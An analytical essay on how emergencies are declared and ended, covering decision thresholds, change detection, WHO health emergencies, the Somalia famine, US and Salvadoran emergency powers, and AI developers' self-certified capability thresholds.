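### How sure a certifier should be

Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed alarm, and p the probability, on the evidence so far, that the emergency is real. Declaring costs F if there is no emergency, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Staying silent costs M if there is one, so its expected cost is p × M. Declaring is cheaper when

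p > F / (F + M)

If a missed alarm does 50 times as much harm as a false one, the threshold for declaring an emergency is a probability of 1/51, or about 2 percent. A certifier who followed this rule would declare many emergencies that were probably not happening. Of the declarations made at the threshold, 50 out of 51 would be false alarms, and none of these would be evidence that the certifier had judged badly.

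The harm from a missed alarm (M) and the harm from a false alarm (F) are both hard to estimate. M should include only the harm that a declaration would have prevented. If a declaration could prevent a tenth of the harm, M would fall from 50 times F to five times F, and the threshold probability for declaring an emergency would rise to about 17 percent. F is easy to underestimate, because people who have heard several false alarms may ignore the next alarm. F also depends on what the declaration allows. A mistaken alert from WHO does much less damage than mistaken martial law, so a president should need stronger evidence to impose martial law than WHO needs to issue an alert.

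### Rare emergencies

Even an accurate panel will raise mostly false alarms if real emergencies are rare enough. The panel in which two of three certifiers must agree detects 89.6 percent of real emergencies and raises a false alarm in 2.8 percent of other events. If 1 percent of 10,000 events are real emergencies, the panel will declare an emergency in about 90 of those 100 and in about 277 of the other 9,900, so only about 24 percent of its declarations will be right.

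When the panel declares an emergency, the chance that it is real is 24 percent, far above the 2 percent threshold. When the panel stays silent, the chance is only about 0.1 percent, well below it. The panel is therefore useful at this threshold, although the public will see three false alarms for every real emergency.

Someone can also screen events before they reach the panel. If half of the events that reach it are real emergencies, about 97 percent of its declarations will be right. WHO's committees seem closer to this case. Hemmat et al. (2025) examined 101 committee statements on ten events between 2009 and 2023, seven of which were declared PHEICs. Governments and WHO staff had already filtered out most outbreaks, and any real emergency they filtered out would not appear in these statements.

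Nobody can calculate the committees' own error rates from this record, because that would require a way to tell whether the condition had occurred without relying on the committees. Hemmat et al. also confirmed earlier findings that the committees applied the criteria inconsistently. The committee on the 2009 influenza didn't call the outbreak extraordinary when it advised declaring an emergency, but it later justified ending the emergency by saying that the outbreak was no longer extraordinary.

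### How much delay accuracy costs

In practice evidence arrives over time, so a certifier can also wait for more. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a way of doing this in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM test:

1. Work out how the data should look in normal times and in an emergency.
2. Score each new observation by the logarithm of how many times likelier it is in an emergency than in normal times. The score is negative if the observation looks normal.
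3. Add the score to a running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. Otherwise a long quiet period would make the test slow to react.
4. Declare when the total reaches a level chosen in advance.

A higher level means fewer false alarms and a longer wait. The mathematician Gary Lorden worked out the terms of this trade in 1971. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains that for a given limit on false alarms, no method has the shortest delay for every possible starting date. Lorden therefore compared methods by their worst-case delay. He showed that on this measure the CUSUM test approaches the best possible result as false alarms become rarer, according to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012). Later work proved that it is exactly optimal, as *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) reports. The expected delay is roughly

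delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / information per observation

Here "information" means the average score that an observation adds during an emergency. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the test to language models that start making things up, offers the intuition that the limit on false alarms determines how much evidence the detector must collect, and that each observation supplies a certain amount of it.

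Suppose each observation carries 0.5 units of information. If the certifier accepts one false alarm in every 100 observations, the delay is 4.6 / 0.5, or about 9.2 observations. If it accepts one in 1,000, the delay is about 13.8. Cutting false alarms to a tenth therefore adds about 4.6 observations of delay. With weekly reports, that is about a month, long enough for an epidemic that doubles every week to grow 24-fold.

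Better data can improve both speed and accuracy. With one unit of information per observation instead of 0.5, a certifier who accepts one false alarm in 1,000 waits 6.9 observations, less than the 9.2 needed with the poorer data by the certifier who accepted more false alarms. Spending on laboratories may therefore help more than arguing over where to set the threshold. Data that carry no information about the danger, such as the results of the first Ebola tests in Ituri in 2026, are useless at any threshold.

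The formula assumes that the emergency starts at one moment, that the observations are independent, and that someone knows beforehand what the data will look like. A new disease violates the last assumption and probably the others. The certifiers described below kept no running score, so the formula shows what they were trading off but can't be used to measure how well they did it.

### Influenza in 2009

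The table compares five well-known declarations. The interval in the last column may be longer than the delay, because the condition may not have existed yet when officials first identified the danger.

| Emergency | First identification or warning | Declaration | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | Mid-April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | About 10 days |
| Ebola, West Africa | March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | Over four months |
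| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | Nearly a year |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
| Famine, Somalia | August 2010 | 20 July 2011 | 11 months |

The fastest of these declarations, over the new H1N1 influenza virus, drew the loudest complaints of a false alarm. WHO declared a PHEIC after the committee's first meeting, although the committee said it needed more information. On 11 June 2009, WHO announced Phase 6, the top phase of its separate scale for influenza pandemics. The pandemic turned out milder than many had feared, and critics said that WHO had exaggerated the danger. The Phase 6 announcement activated some governments' contracts to buy vaccine, and some critics claimed that WHO had rushed it to enrich vaccine makers.

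A review committee convened by WHO's director-general answered both charges in *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). It argued that critics should judge the decision by what people knew at the time. In a study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 had become critically ill, and 41 percent of those 58 had died. In August 2009 advisers to the American president published a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States. The midpoint of that range was about five times the later estimate of actual deaths. The severity remained very uncertain until well after governments had to order vaccine.

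The reviewers investigated the charge about vaccine makers by interviewing staff, advisers and companies and reading internal documents. They found no evidence of commercial influence, and pointed out that WHO had delayed declaring Phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in communities in several regions. The reviewers were not complete outsiders, but they also criticised WHO for behaviour that had made the accusation believable. WHO had kept the emergency committee's membership secret for over a year, and five of the members had declared potential conflicts of interest.

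By the definition used here, WHO's 2009 pandemic declaration was not a false alarm. Phase 6 depended only on how far a new virus had spread, and this one was crossing borders. The critics' complaint was about severity, which was not part of the trigger. Their confusion was partly understandable, since a WHO web page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and WHO then changed such pages without explanation. The reviewers wanted WHO to measure severity and report it alongside spread, without making it part of the definition of a pandemic.

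### Ebola and COVID-19

Laboratories identified Ebola in Guinea in March 2014, and WHO declared a PHEIC in early August. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* argues that the outbreak already met the legal criteria in March. If so, WHO was responsible for the whole delay. That judgment may be too harsh for the first weeks, because past outbreaks gave officials little reason to expect one this large. *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* notes that the epidemic eventually grew larger than all previous Ebola outbreaks combined. But the virus had reached Liberia and Sierra Leone by the end of May, and it is hard to see which criterion was still unmet in June and July.

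In eastern Congo the government announced an Ebola outbreak on 1 August 2018. The committee advised against declaring a PHEIC in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. Hemmat et al. show that at these meetings it accepted that the event was extraordinary and that the cases in Uganda were international spread. It advised against a declaration partly because it thought formal recommendations would not improve the response. On 17 July 2019, after a case in Goma, a city of two million, it changed its advice and WHO declared a PHEIC. By then more than 1,600 people had died. The committee also said that it wanted the world to take notice. Neither this reason nor its earlier one for advising against a declaration is among the criteria. The delay was about five weeks, counting only from the cases in Uganda.

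The committee on COVID-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided, so WHO did not declare an emergency. China had confirmed 557 cases by then. When the committee met again on 30 January, China had confirmed more than 7,700 cases and other countries more than 80, and WHO declared an emergency that day. The eight-day wait was short compared with the wait for Ebola, but confirmed cases rose about fourteenfold during it, partly because of wider testing.

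The coronavirus reached 25 countries in under two months, and the PHEIC criteria concern international spread, so spread alone could explain the faster declaration. Maffioli (2020), in *How Is the World Responding to the Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)*, attributed the faster international response to China's importance in the world economy. This is also possible, though it would be a troubling reason to declare an emergency sooner.

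### Somalia in 2011

The UN declared famine in two regions of southern Somalia on 20 July 2011, and in four more areas over the next two months. Two early warning systems had been raising the alarm for 11 months. They issued a specific warning of famine in March 2011, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012).

Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, combined more than 200 household surveys with a statistical model to estimate how many people died who would otherwise have lived. Their best estimate was 258,000 between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them children under five. According to Global Issues' *Another Somalian Famine* (2017), about 120,000 people, a little under half of that total, had died before the declaration. Both numbers are uncertain because they depend on how many deaths would have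 happened anyway, and on other assumptions the total could be as low as 143,000.

Slow certification was not to blame for all of the earlier deaths. The evidence for the declaration came from 16 surveys in July 2011, which found malnutrition above the famine threshold in 11 of the places surveyed and death rates above the threshold in five (FEWS NET 2012). Such surveys ask households about the previous three months, so some places had probably crossed the threshold weeks before the declaration. Deaths caused by the crisis had passed 20,000 a month in May. But people who died in late 2010 probably died before anyone could truthfully have certified a famine, because the definition requires a very high death rate. Faster surveys might have brought the declaration forward by weeks, but saving the people who died earlier would have required donors to act on a forecast.

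### Whether certifiers learn the wrong lesson

The criticism of 2009 can't fully explain WHO's slowness in 2014. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* gives the common explanation that this criticism had made WHO timid, and the timing fits. Between the two events, WHO's committee on MERS, a coronavirus disease, repeatedly declined to recommend a declaration. But the same article traces WHO's retreat from active disease control to 2006, three years before the influenza pandemic.

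If certifiers simply overcorrect, WHO should have declared emergencies more quickly after 2014, when critics called it slow. It declared a PHEIC over Zika in 2016, while its committee still saw considerable gaps in knowledge. But it declined to declare one over yellow fever that year, and later waited almost a year to declare one over the outbreak in eastern Congo. Each of these decisions concerned a different disease, and nobody can know how WHO would have handled Ebola without the quarrel over influenza. The theory is plausible, but about ten decisions are too few to confirm or reject it.

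A single outcome should not move a certifier's threshold much. A mild pandemic is some evidence about how often new influenza viruses are mild, but little evidence about the relative harm of the two errors. The reviewers of 2009 warned against reading a trend into four influenza pandemics. They also described a common view in public health that, under uncertainty, "it is better to err on the side of safety", which is roughly what the cost formula implies when M is large. They didn't advise WHO to declare less readily, so anyone who drew that lesson took it from the critics.

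There is better evidence that WHO and its members failed to act on the right lessons. In 2011, the reviewers, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, recommended an emergency fund of at least $100 million. Five years after the influenza pandemic, Fineberg knew of no steps to create it, according to CIDRAP's *Fineberg*. WHO's members set one up in 2015, after Ebola had killed thousands. *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* points out that many of the recommendations expert panels made after that epidemic repeated conclusions from an outbreak in Kikwit, Congo, 20 years earlier.

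### Whether a declaration speeds the response

Somalia is the best evidence that a famine declaration can have a strong effect. The day after the declaration, a UN appeal for $535 million was still more than $250 million short (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. declares famine in southern Somalia*, 2011). Substantial funding began to arrive only after the declaration, according to PreventionWeb's *Aid policy*. Seal and Bailey similarly found that agencies did not expand their work until then (*The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, 2013). The UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia later accepted that they could have done more before July (UN News, 2013).

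It is much less clear how many lives the declaration saved. Maxwell, Majid and colleagues (2016) report in *Facing famine* that deaths had probably peaked by the time the UN declared famine. The declaration mobilised a large response, but the rains also returned and food prices fell quickly, and all three helped bring deaths under control by early 2012. No comparable region had the rain and cheaper food without the declaration, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

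An earlier declaration might have met the same obstacles that blocked the warnings. Seal and Bailey blame politics more than poor information. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the area and banned the World Food Programme, which had already withdrawn. Aid workers feared prosecution under American anti-terrorism law if aid reached the group, and funding for the area fell by half between 2008 and 2011. Agencies did not enlarge their appeal, because they thought donors would refuse.

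In West Africa, a declaration wasn't enough by itself to bring a quick response. The American government committed $750 million and 3,000 military personnel six weeks after the PHEIC was declared. In that time Ebola cases rose from about 1,100 to over 6,500, according to *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies*. The commitment might have come even later without the PHEIC, so we can't judge from the delay how large the declaration's effect was. After the COVID-19 declaration, most governments in Europe and the Americas likewise waited until March to impose strict measures.

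Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg compared the responses to H1N1, Ebola and Zika. According to a summary by York University, they concluded that slow political mobilisation caused more delay than poor surveillance. This suggests that faster certification would remove only part of the delay. They studied only three cases, all of which ended in a declaration, so they could propose explanations but couldn't measure the effect of a declaration.

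Waiting for a certificate can slow the response. *Early detection of cholera epidemics to support control in fragile states* found that in 29 of 67 outbreaks, about two weeks or more passed between the first patient's symptoms and the response. Remoteness and war explained some of these delays, but in Iraq and South Sudan officials waited for laboratory confirmation before declaring an outbreak and responding fully. In the Central African Republic, the delay was partly due to waiting for a government declaration.

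Donors can also wait for a formal declaration before they respond to famine. Devex's *Are slow famine declarations costing lives* quotes the view that the classification doesn't come too late and that donors should act before it. A Chatham House study, summarised by GSDRC, concluded that governments will act early only if they expect to gain politically and to face consequences for doing nothing. A formal declaration probably makes those consequences worse, which would explain why money follows it.

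Later droughts in Somalia show that a large response doesn't require a famine declaration. Nobody declared famine there in 2017–2019 or 2022–2024, and aid agencies acted earlier in 2017 than they had in 2011. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) estimated 79,600 excess deaths in the first period and 71,100 in the second, with a range of 28,200 to 125,100 for the second. Both estimates are far lower than the toll in 2011, but the droughts, the state of the war and the methods of estimation all differed, so the fall in deaths doesn't measure the value of acting early.

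None of these studies compares similar emergencies with and without a declaration. M includes only the harm that a declaration prevents, so without such comparisons it is uncertain, and a certifier has to guess its value when choosing a threshold.

### Graded alerts

A single declaration forces a certifier to use one threshold for every action. Sending test kits to a hospital wastes little if the outbreak fades, while closing schools is costly either way. The cost formula gives each action its own threshold, as in this example with invented ratios:

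| Action | Cost of a missed alarm compared with a false one | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Send staff and test kits | 50 times | 2% |
| Order vaccine in bulk | 10 times | 9% |
| Close schools | Equal | 50% |

This is a good argument for several levels of alert, provided that each one starts a different action. WHO's six-phase influenza scale did not meet this condition in 2009. The reviewers complained that it had more phases than there were different responses, and suggested using three: baseline, alert and pandemic. Having two systems at once added to the confusion. On 25 April 2009 WHO declared an international emergency while its influenza scale stayed at Phase 3, which did not indicate sustained spread between people.

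Somalia had something close to graded alerts in 2011. Chatham House's *Managing Famine Risk* charts the warnings alongside the money raised. The warnings went from a possible extreme crisis to a call for large-scale planning, then to a possible famine if the spring rains failed, and finally to a statement that the worst case was happening. No donor had promised to act at any of these levels, and the lower ones may even have made it easier to wait for the top one.

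Seal and Bailey suggested funds that pay out automatically on early warning triggers agreed in advance, so that politicians wouldn't have to decide again in each crisis. The pandemic bonds worked in roughly this way and paid late, because their designers had set the conditions to avoid false alarms. A fund that paid on a forecast of famine would sometimes send food to places where the rains then came. Unless its donors accepted this beforehand, they would probably make the trigger stricter after the first false alarm.

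## Who certifies that an emergency is over

The official who declared an emergency is often a poor choice to certify that it has ended. A president who ends an emergency gives up the powers it brought him and risks being blamed if an attack follows. The harm from keeping emergency measures a year too long is more spread out and harder to blame on anyone.

The end of an emergency is also harder to date than its beginning, because one attack shows that a danger exists, but a quiet month doesn't show that it has gone. Suppose an active terrorist group attacks once a year on average, at random times. The chance that it does nothing for a whole year is e⁻¹, or about 37 percent, so one quiet year is weak evidence that the group has disbanded. The chance of three quiet years in a row is e⁻³, or about 5 percent, so a cautious certifier might wait that long before concluding that the danger is over.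 Even then, the group may be quiet only because the emergency powers are restraining it.

### If nobody says anything

Since the holder of the powers has reasons to stay silent, the default matters a great deal.

| If nobody acts | Who has to make the effort | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Powers continue until someone revokes them | Those who want them to end | American emergencies before 1976 |
| Powers lapse unless someone renews them | Those who want to keep them | American emergencies now, El Salvador's since 2022 |
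| Powers end on a fixed date | Those who want new powers | American tariffs in 2026 |

Under the first default, people can forget an emergency. In the early 1970s the US Senate set up a committee to study what would happen if the country ended the only national emergency it knew of, which President Truman had declared in 1950 over "communist imperialism". The committee found that four were in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). President Nixon had declared two of them, and the oldest was Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, as Becky Little recounts for History.com. Article 16 of France's constitution still works this way, and its checks at 30 and 60 days produce only opinions.

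If emergency powers end on a fixed date, no one has to certify that the emergency is over. After the Supreme Court ended President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, he imposed a 10 percent global tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs for only 150 days unless Congress extends them (Fortune, 2026). The tariffs expired on 24 July, and no official had to find that the underlying balance-of-payments problem was over. But the administration turned to other tariff laws, according to S&P Global's *US trade policy is shifting from temporary tariffs to enduring leverage* (2026). A fixed date ends only one power, so it constrains a government less when that government has several. Because the date applies regardless of conditions, it can also end a power in the middle of a real emergency.

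### The National Emergencies Act

Congress responded to the committee's discovery with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the four old emergencies and made new ones lapse after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing them. Under the U.S. Code, each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" every six months on whether to end the emergency. The Act also let the two chambers end an emergency at any time by concurrent resolution, which needs only simple majorities and no presidential signature.

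Emergencies have turned out to be easy to renew. The oldest one still in force dates from 14 November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, and President Trump renewed it on 3 November 2026 for a 48th year. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) gives as reasons that relations with Iran are not yet normal and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements they signed in January 1981. Both may be true, but neither shows that the situation of 1979 is still an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The president certifies an emergency because he wants to keep measures that legally depend on one.

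The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations. At least 47 were in force on 24 June 2026, and the status of about seven more is unclear. Most of them support sanctions on foreign governments, groups or individuals. A few emergencies have ended because nobody renewed them, apparently including the one over H1N1 influenza in 2009. Missing the renewal deadline may have little effect, though. A second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the notice was late, and the president then renewed it as usual.

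A government may also renew an emergency without giving new reasons. According to *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026), Trump declared an emergency over insufficient energy supply in January 2025 and extended it a year later without further explanation. Diamond, a lawyer at an environmental law centre, argues that the administration undermined its own claim of a shortage by blocking wind power.

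Congress has mostly ignored its duty to review emergencies every six months. One supporter of the bill told the House in 1975 that members were deliberately forcing themselves to confront emergencies periodically. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980, but the Congressional Research Service found no public record of another review until 2005. It reports that Congress now treats the provision as an optional opportunity to vote.

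The Supreme Court removed the other safeguard in 1983. In *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, it held that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a resolution that never goes to the president. Two years later Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, said that a president who disagreed with Congress would produce the same impasse under either kind of resolution. That was fair once the Court had made the old kind worthless, but the 1976 design had let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. If everyone votes, a president now needs the support of only 34 of the 100 senators to keep an emergency going.

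| Year | Emergency | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | President Bush revoked it 14 days after a member introduced a resolution |
| 2019 | Southern border | Both chambers voted twice to end it, and Trump vetoed both resolutions |
| 2022 | COVID-19 | The Senate voted twice to end it, and the House did not act |
| 2023 | COVID-19 | Both chambers voted to end it, and President Biden signed |
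| 2023 | Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria | The House rejected all five resolutions, none of which won more than 30 votes |
| 2025 | Trade emergencies over Brazil, Canada and global tariffs | The Senate voted to end all three |
| 2026 | Canada | The House voted to end it |

By February 2025 members had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only the one on COVID-19 had become law. Biden had already said he would end that emergency a month later. In the Katrina case, though, Bush acted on the fourteenth of the 15 days that a committee has to report a resolution before members can try to force it to the floor. He may have had other reasons, but the timing suggests that the prospect of a vote can influence a president even when Congress probably could not override a veto.

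House majorities have also avoided votes on ending an emergency by switching off the Act's fast-track procedure, which they can do because each chamber sets its own rules. Democrats did this in 2019 and 2021, and Republicans did it repeatedly in 2025, according to the National Taxpayers Union (2026). The Senate's three votes that October (52–48, 50–46 and 51–47, according to Senator Murkowski's office) therefore led to no House vote at the time. In February 2026 three Republicans helped defeat a rule that would have blocked votes until August (Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026)). The House then voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs. CFR's *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* (2026) called this a symbolic victory. In June the Brennan Center still listed none of the three trade emergencies as terminated.

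### Twelve years of polio

Unlike Congress, WHO's polio committee reviews its emergency on schedule. The director-general declared the international spread of poliovirus a public health emergency of international concern on 5 May 2014 and asked for a reassessment every three months, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* (2026). The committee met for the 45th time on 14 May 2026, and the director-general extended the temporary recommendations again.

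There is little sign that the committee is neglectful or wants power for itself. Eight of its nine members attended the October 2025 meeting and heard from affected countries (WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025)). At the next meeting, in January 2026, members unanimously agreed that the risk of international spread still amounted to a PHEIC but not to a pandemic emergency (WHO (2026)).

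The polio committee's reasons for extending the emergency have changed little. Wild poliovirus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan and crosses the border between them. Elsewhere, the weakened virus in the oral vaccine has mutated and caused outbreaks where too few children are immune. Conflict keeps vaccinators away from some children, and weak surveillance lets the virus spread unnoticed. In May 2026 the committee heard from Afghanistan, Pakistan, Malawi, Nigeria, Somalia and Togo. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives targets of stopping the wild virus in 2026 and outbreaks of the main vaccine-derived type by 2028, 14 years after the emergency began.

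Critics argue that a permanent alert loses its meaning. A PHEIC is supposed to mark an extraordinary event, and a health minister learns almost nothing from the 45th announcement that polio still qualifies. The same label then has to convey urgency when a new Ebola epidemic begins. The committee has acknowledged concerns about the length of the emergency and replied that the situation remains extraordinary and needs international coordination. This reply has some merit, since the last cases of a disease are often the hardest to prevent, and donors might take the end of the alert to mean that the work is done. Nobody has measured whether a long alert weakens later ones or whether ending it would affect donors.

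Still, most of this supports continuing the work, which WHO could do without a PHEIC. The International Health Regulations also provide for standing recommendations, which suit lasting risks and do not require a PHEIC. WHO issued some for COVID-19 after ending that emergency in 2023. Under the Regulations, temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the PHEIC was determined. Those for polio have lasted longer, which the Regulations allow only if each review counts as a new determination. That reading leaves the limit with little force.

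Polio does have a separate body, the Global Commission for the Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication, that judges whether the virus is gone. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *27th meeting of the Global Commission for the Certification of Eradication* (2026) reports on its work. The commission doesn't declare emergencies, so it has no earlier declaration of its own to defend. But eradication is a much stricter condition than the end of a PHEIC. Polio could stop being an extraordinary international event years before the last virus disappears, and only the director-general can declare the PHEIC over.

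### El Salvador's monthly votes

On paper, El Salvador has one of the strictest rules for ending an emergency. Its constitution allows the suspension of certain rights for 30 days during serious disturbances of public order, among other grounds. The legislature can extend the suspension for another 30 days by a new decree if the circumstances that caused it continue. Without a new decree, the rights return automatically.

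El Salvador's *Decreto N° 333* (Legislative Assembly, 2022) began the current state of exception on 27 March 2022, after gangs had killed 87 people in three days. It suspended freedom of association, the privacy of communications and several protections for people under arrest. Police have since detained more than 80,000 people. The Assembly approved the 54th extension of the state of exception in August 2026, according to Dinero (2026).

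Monthly confirmation has not restrained the government because the government controls the votes. The cabinet asks for each extension, and the Assembly waives its normal procedure every time (El Salvador Now's *Legislative Assembly Keeps State of Exception in Force* (2025)). The president's party and its allies supply 57 of the 60 votes, more than the 48 (80 percent) that Ackerman's rising majorities would eventually require.

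The level of violence has changed far more than the votes on the state of exception. Centroamérica 360 (2025) reported 114 homicides in all of 2024, not many more than in those three days of March 2022. In the August 2026 debate, a deputy from the governing party said that 1,190 of the about 1,600 days since the state of exception began had passed without a homicide. These are the government's figures, but the fall in killings is too large for a dispute over counting to explain.

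Deputies defend the emergency by crediting it with the low figures. According to ZOL FM (2026), the decree for the 47th extension cited the continued existence of "terrorist groups" and the risk of a setback unless the state eradicated their activity completely. It also cited recent gang violence in Guatemala. This condition differs from the one in 2022 because a wave of killings ends, while a government can nearly always say that some gang members remain.

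The deputies may be right that violence would return, but no result could count against them. They could cite a rise in killings as evidence that the country needs the emergency, or a fall as evidence that it works. The Assembly could test the claim by restoring one right at a time, or all of them in the quietest regions first, and watching whether violence returns. It could also state in the decree how low violence must fall for the emergency to end. It could do either when it renews the emergency every 30 days.

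### A law that expires when the facts change

American judges once held that an emergency law can stop applying without anyone repealing it. Congress regulated rents in Washington in 1919, when the First World War had left the city short of housing, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1921 as an emergency measure. In 1922 Congress declared that the emergency continued and extended the law to 22 May 1924. The owners of an apartment building then challenged an order reducing the rents they charged, arguing that the shortage was over.

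According to *Peck v. Fink*, a later case on the same law, the local appeals court left the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether conditions had changed enough to matter. On 21 April 1924, in *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair*, the Supreme Court ruled in the owners' favour on the principle. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that courts should respect a legislature's statement about present facts but need not "shut [their] eyes to an obvious mistake", and that a statement about the future is only "prophecy". A law that depends on an emergency may therefore cease to operate once the emergency ends, even if it was valid when Congress passed it.

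Holmes thought the rent law would already have failed this test in April 1924. But the case concerned an order from 1922, so the justices sent it back for a lower court to establish what housing in Washington had been like at the time. The U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed the principle in a 1934 case about mortgage relief during the Depression, saying that whether an emergency still exists is always open to judicial inquiry.

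Holmes's rule lets a judge with no stake in the emergency powers decide that an emergency is over, and it lets anyone the law harms start the process. It suits a housing shortage, because rents and vacancies provide evidence of one. It has done little about emergencies like the one over Iran. Diamond notes that courts often treat direct challenges to national emergency declarations as political questions, and many emergency statutes require only that a declaration exist, which leaves a judge few facts to check. The rule also leaves people unsure whether a law still applies, because nobody announces the date when the facts change enough to end it. Landlords and tenants in 1922 could not have known whether the rent law still bound them until a court told them years later.

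## AI developers that certify their own danger thresholds

The companies that build the most capable AI models have written emergency rules for themselves. Each rule contains a **capability threshold**, a level of model ability at which the developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer tests its own model, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and then does what the rule requires. The developer therefore certifies the condition itself, although it loses time and money if it finds that the model has crossed the threshold.

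OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches different restrictions to its "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI may keep developing such a model but may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

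### Anthropic: two officers decide

The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic compares its models with the thresholds in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months:

1. Specialists on the staff assess the risks and draft the report.
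2. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make "the ultimate determination". They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission.

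The board and the Trust therefore normally learn of a decision after the two officers have made it. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when a "marginal risk" argument, that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger, plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Requiring approval in this case is sensible, since in a race every company could make the same argument. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a major part, and questions of interpretation generally go to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

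That officer also proposes changes to the policy and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Employees can take their complaints to someone else, and a complaint about the officer can go to a board member. At least 200 employees receive the full report, so many people inside the company could challenge a misleading one. Roughly once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

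### When outsiders must review the report

Anthropic must obtain an external review only if two conditions hold together.

| Condition | Meaning | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| A model is "highly capable" | It crosses the threshold for automated AI research | Anthropic itself |
| The report is "significantly redacted" | Readers of the public version could not tell whether they agree with its conclusions | The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust; any one is enough |

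The Trust can declare the second condition met even if everyone at the company disagrees, which is a good safeguard. But this makes no difference if Anthropic has concluded that no model meets the first condition. So whether outsiders must check the company's work depends on its own finding about automated research.

Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to get around this by requesting a review itself, although that review may be private. It also approves the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. The reviewers see almost everything and have 30 days to comment publicly. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, so their comments may arrive after the two officers have decided. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment and hopes to complete future outside reviews before the board's own review.

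### Doubling the rate of progress

The automated research threshold matters most for these checks, and it is also the hardest to apply. Anthropic will consider it met in either of two situations. In one, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two parts:

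- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to advance at twice the normal rate. The new rate must be double the rate it would otherwise expect, and also double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that progress would probably accelerate further.

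Because gains in AI multiply, doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, two years of progress happen in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

Suppose computing power still grows only threefold in that year. Algorithms would then have to improve 27-fold, since 3 × 27 = 81. At the old pace, that would take three years, because 27 = 3 × 3 × 3. In this example, doubling the pace of overall progress requires tripling the pace of algorithmic progress.

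Anthropic revised the test in July to settle whether AI could meet the threshold just by preventing a slowdown. For example, progress might have slowed from a ninefold to a threefold gain a year without AI tools, but AI researchers kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but the threshold would not be met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might continue unchanged, whereas the threshold is supposed to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That seems a fair reading of the threshold's purpose. A company in that position would still depend heavily on AI researchers, but its separate threshold for sabotage could cover that danger.

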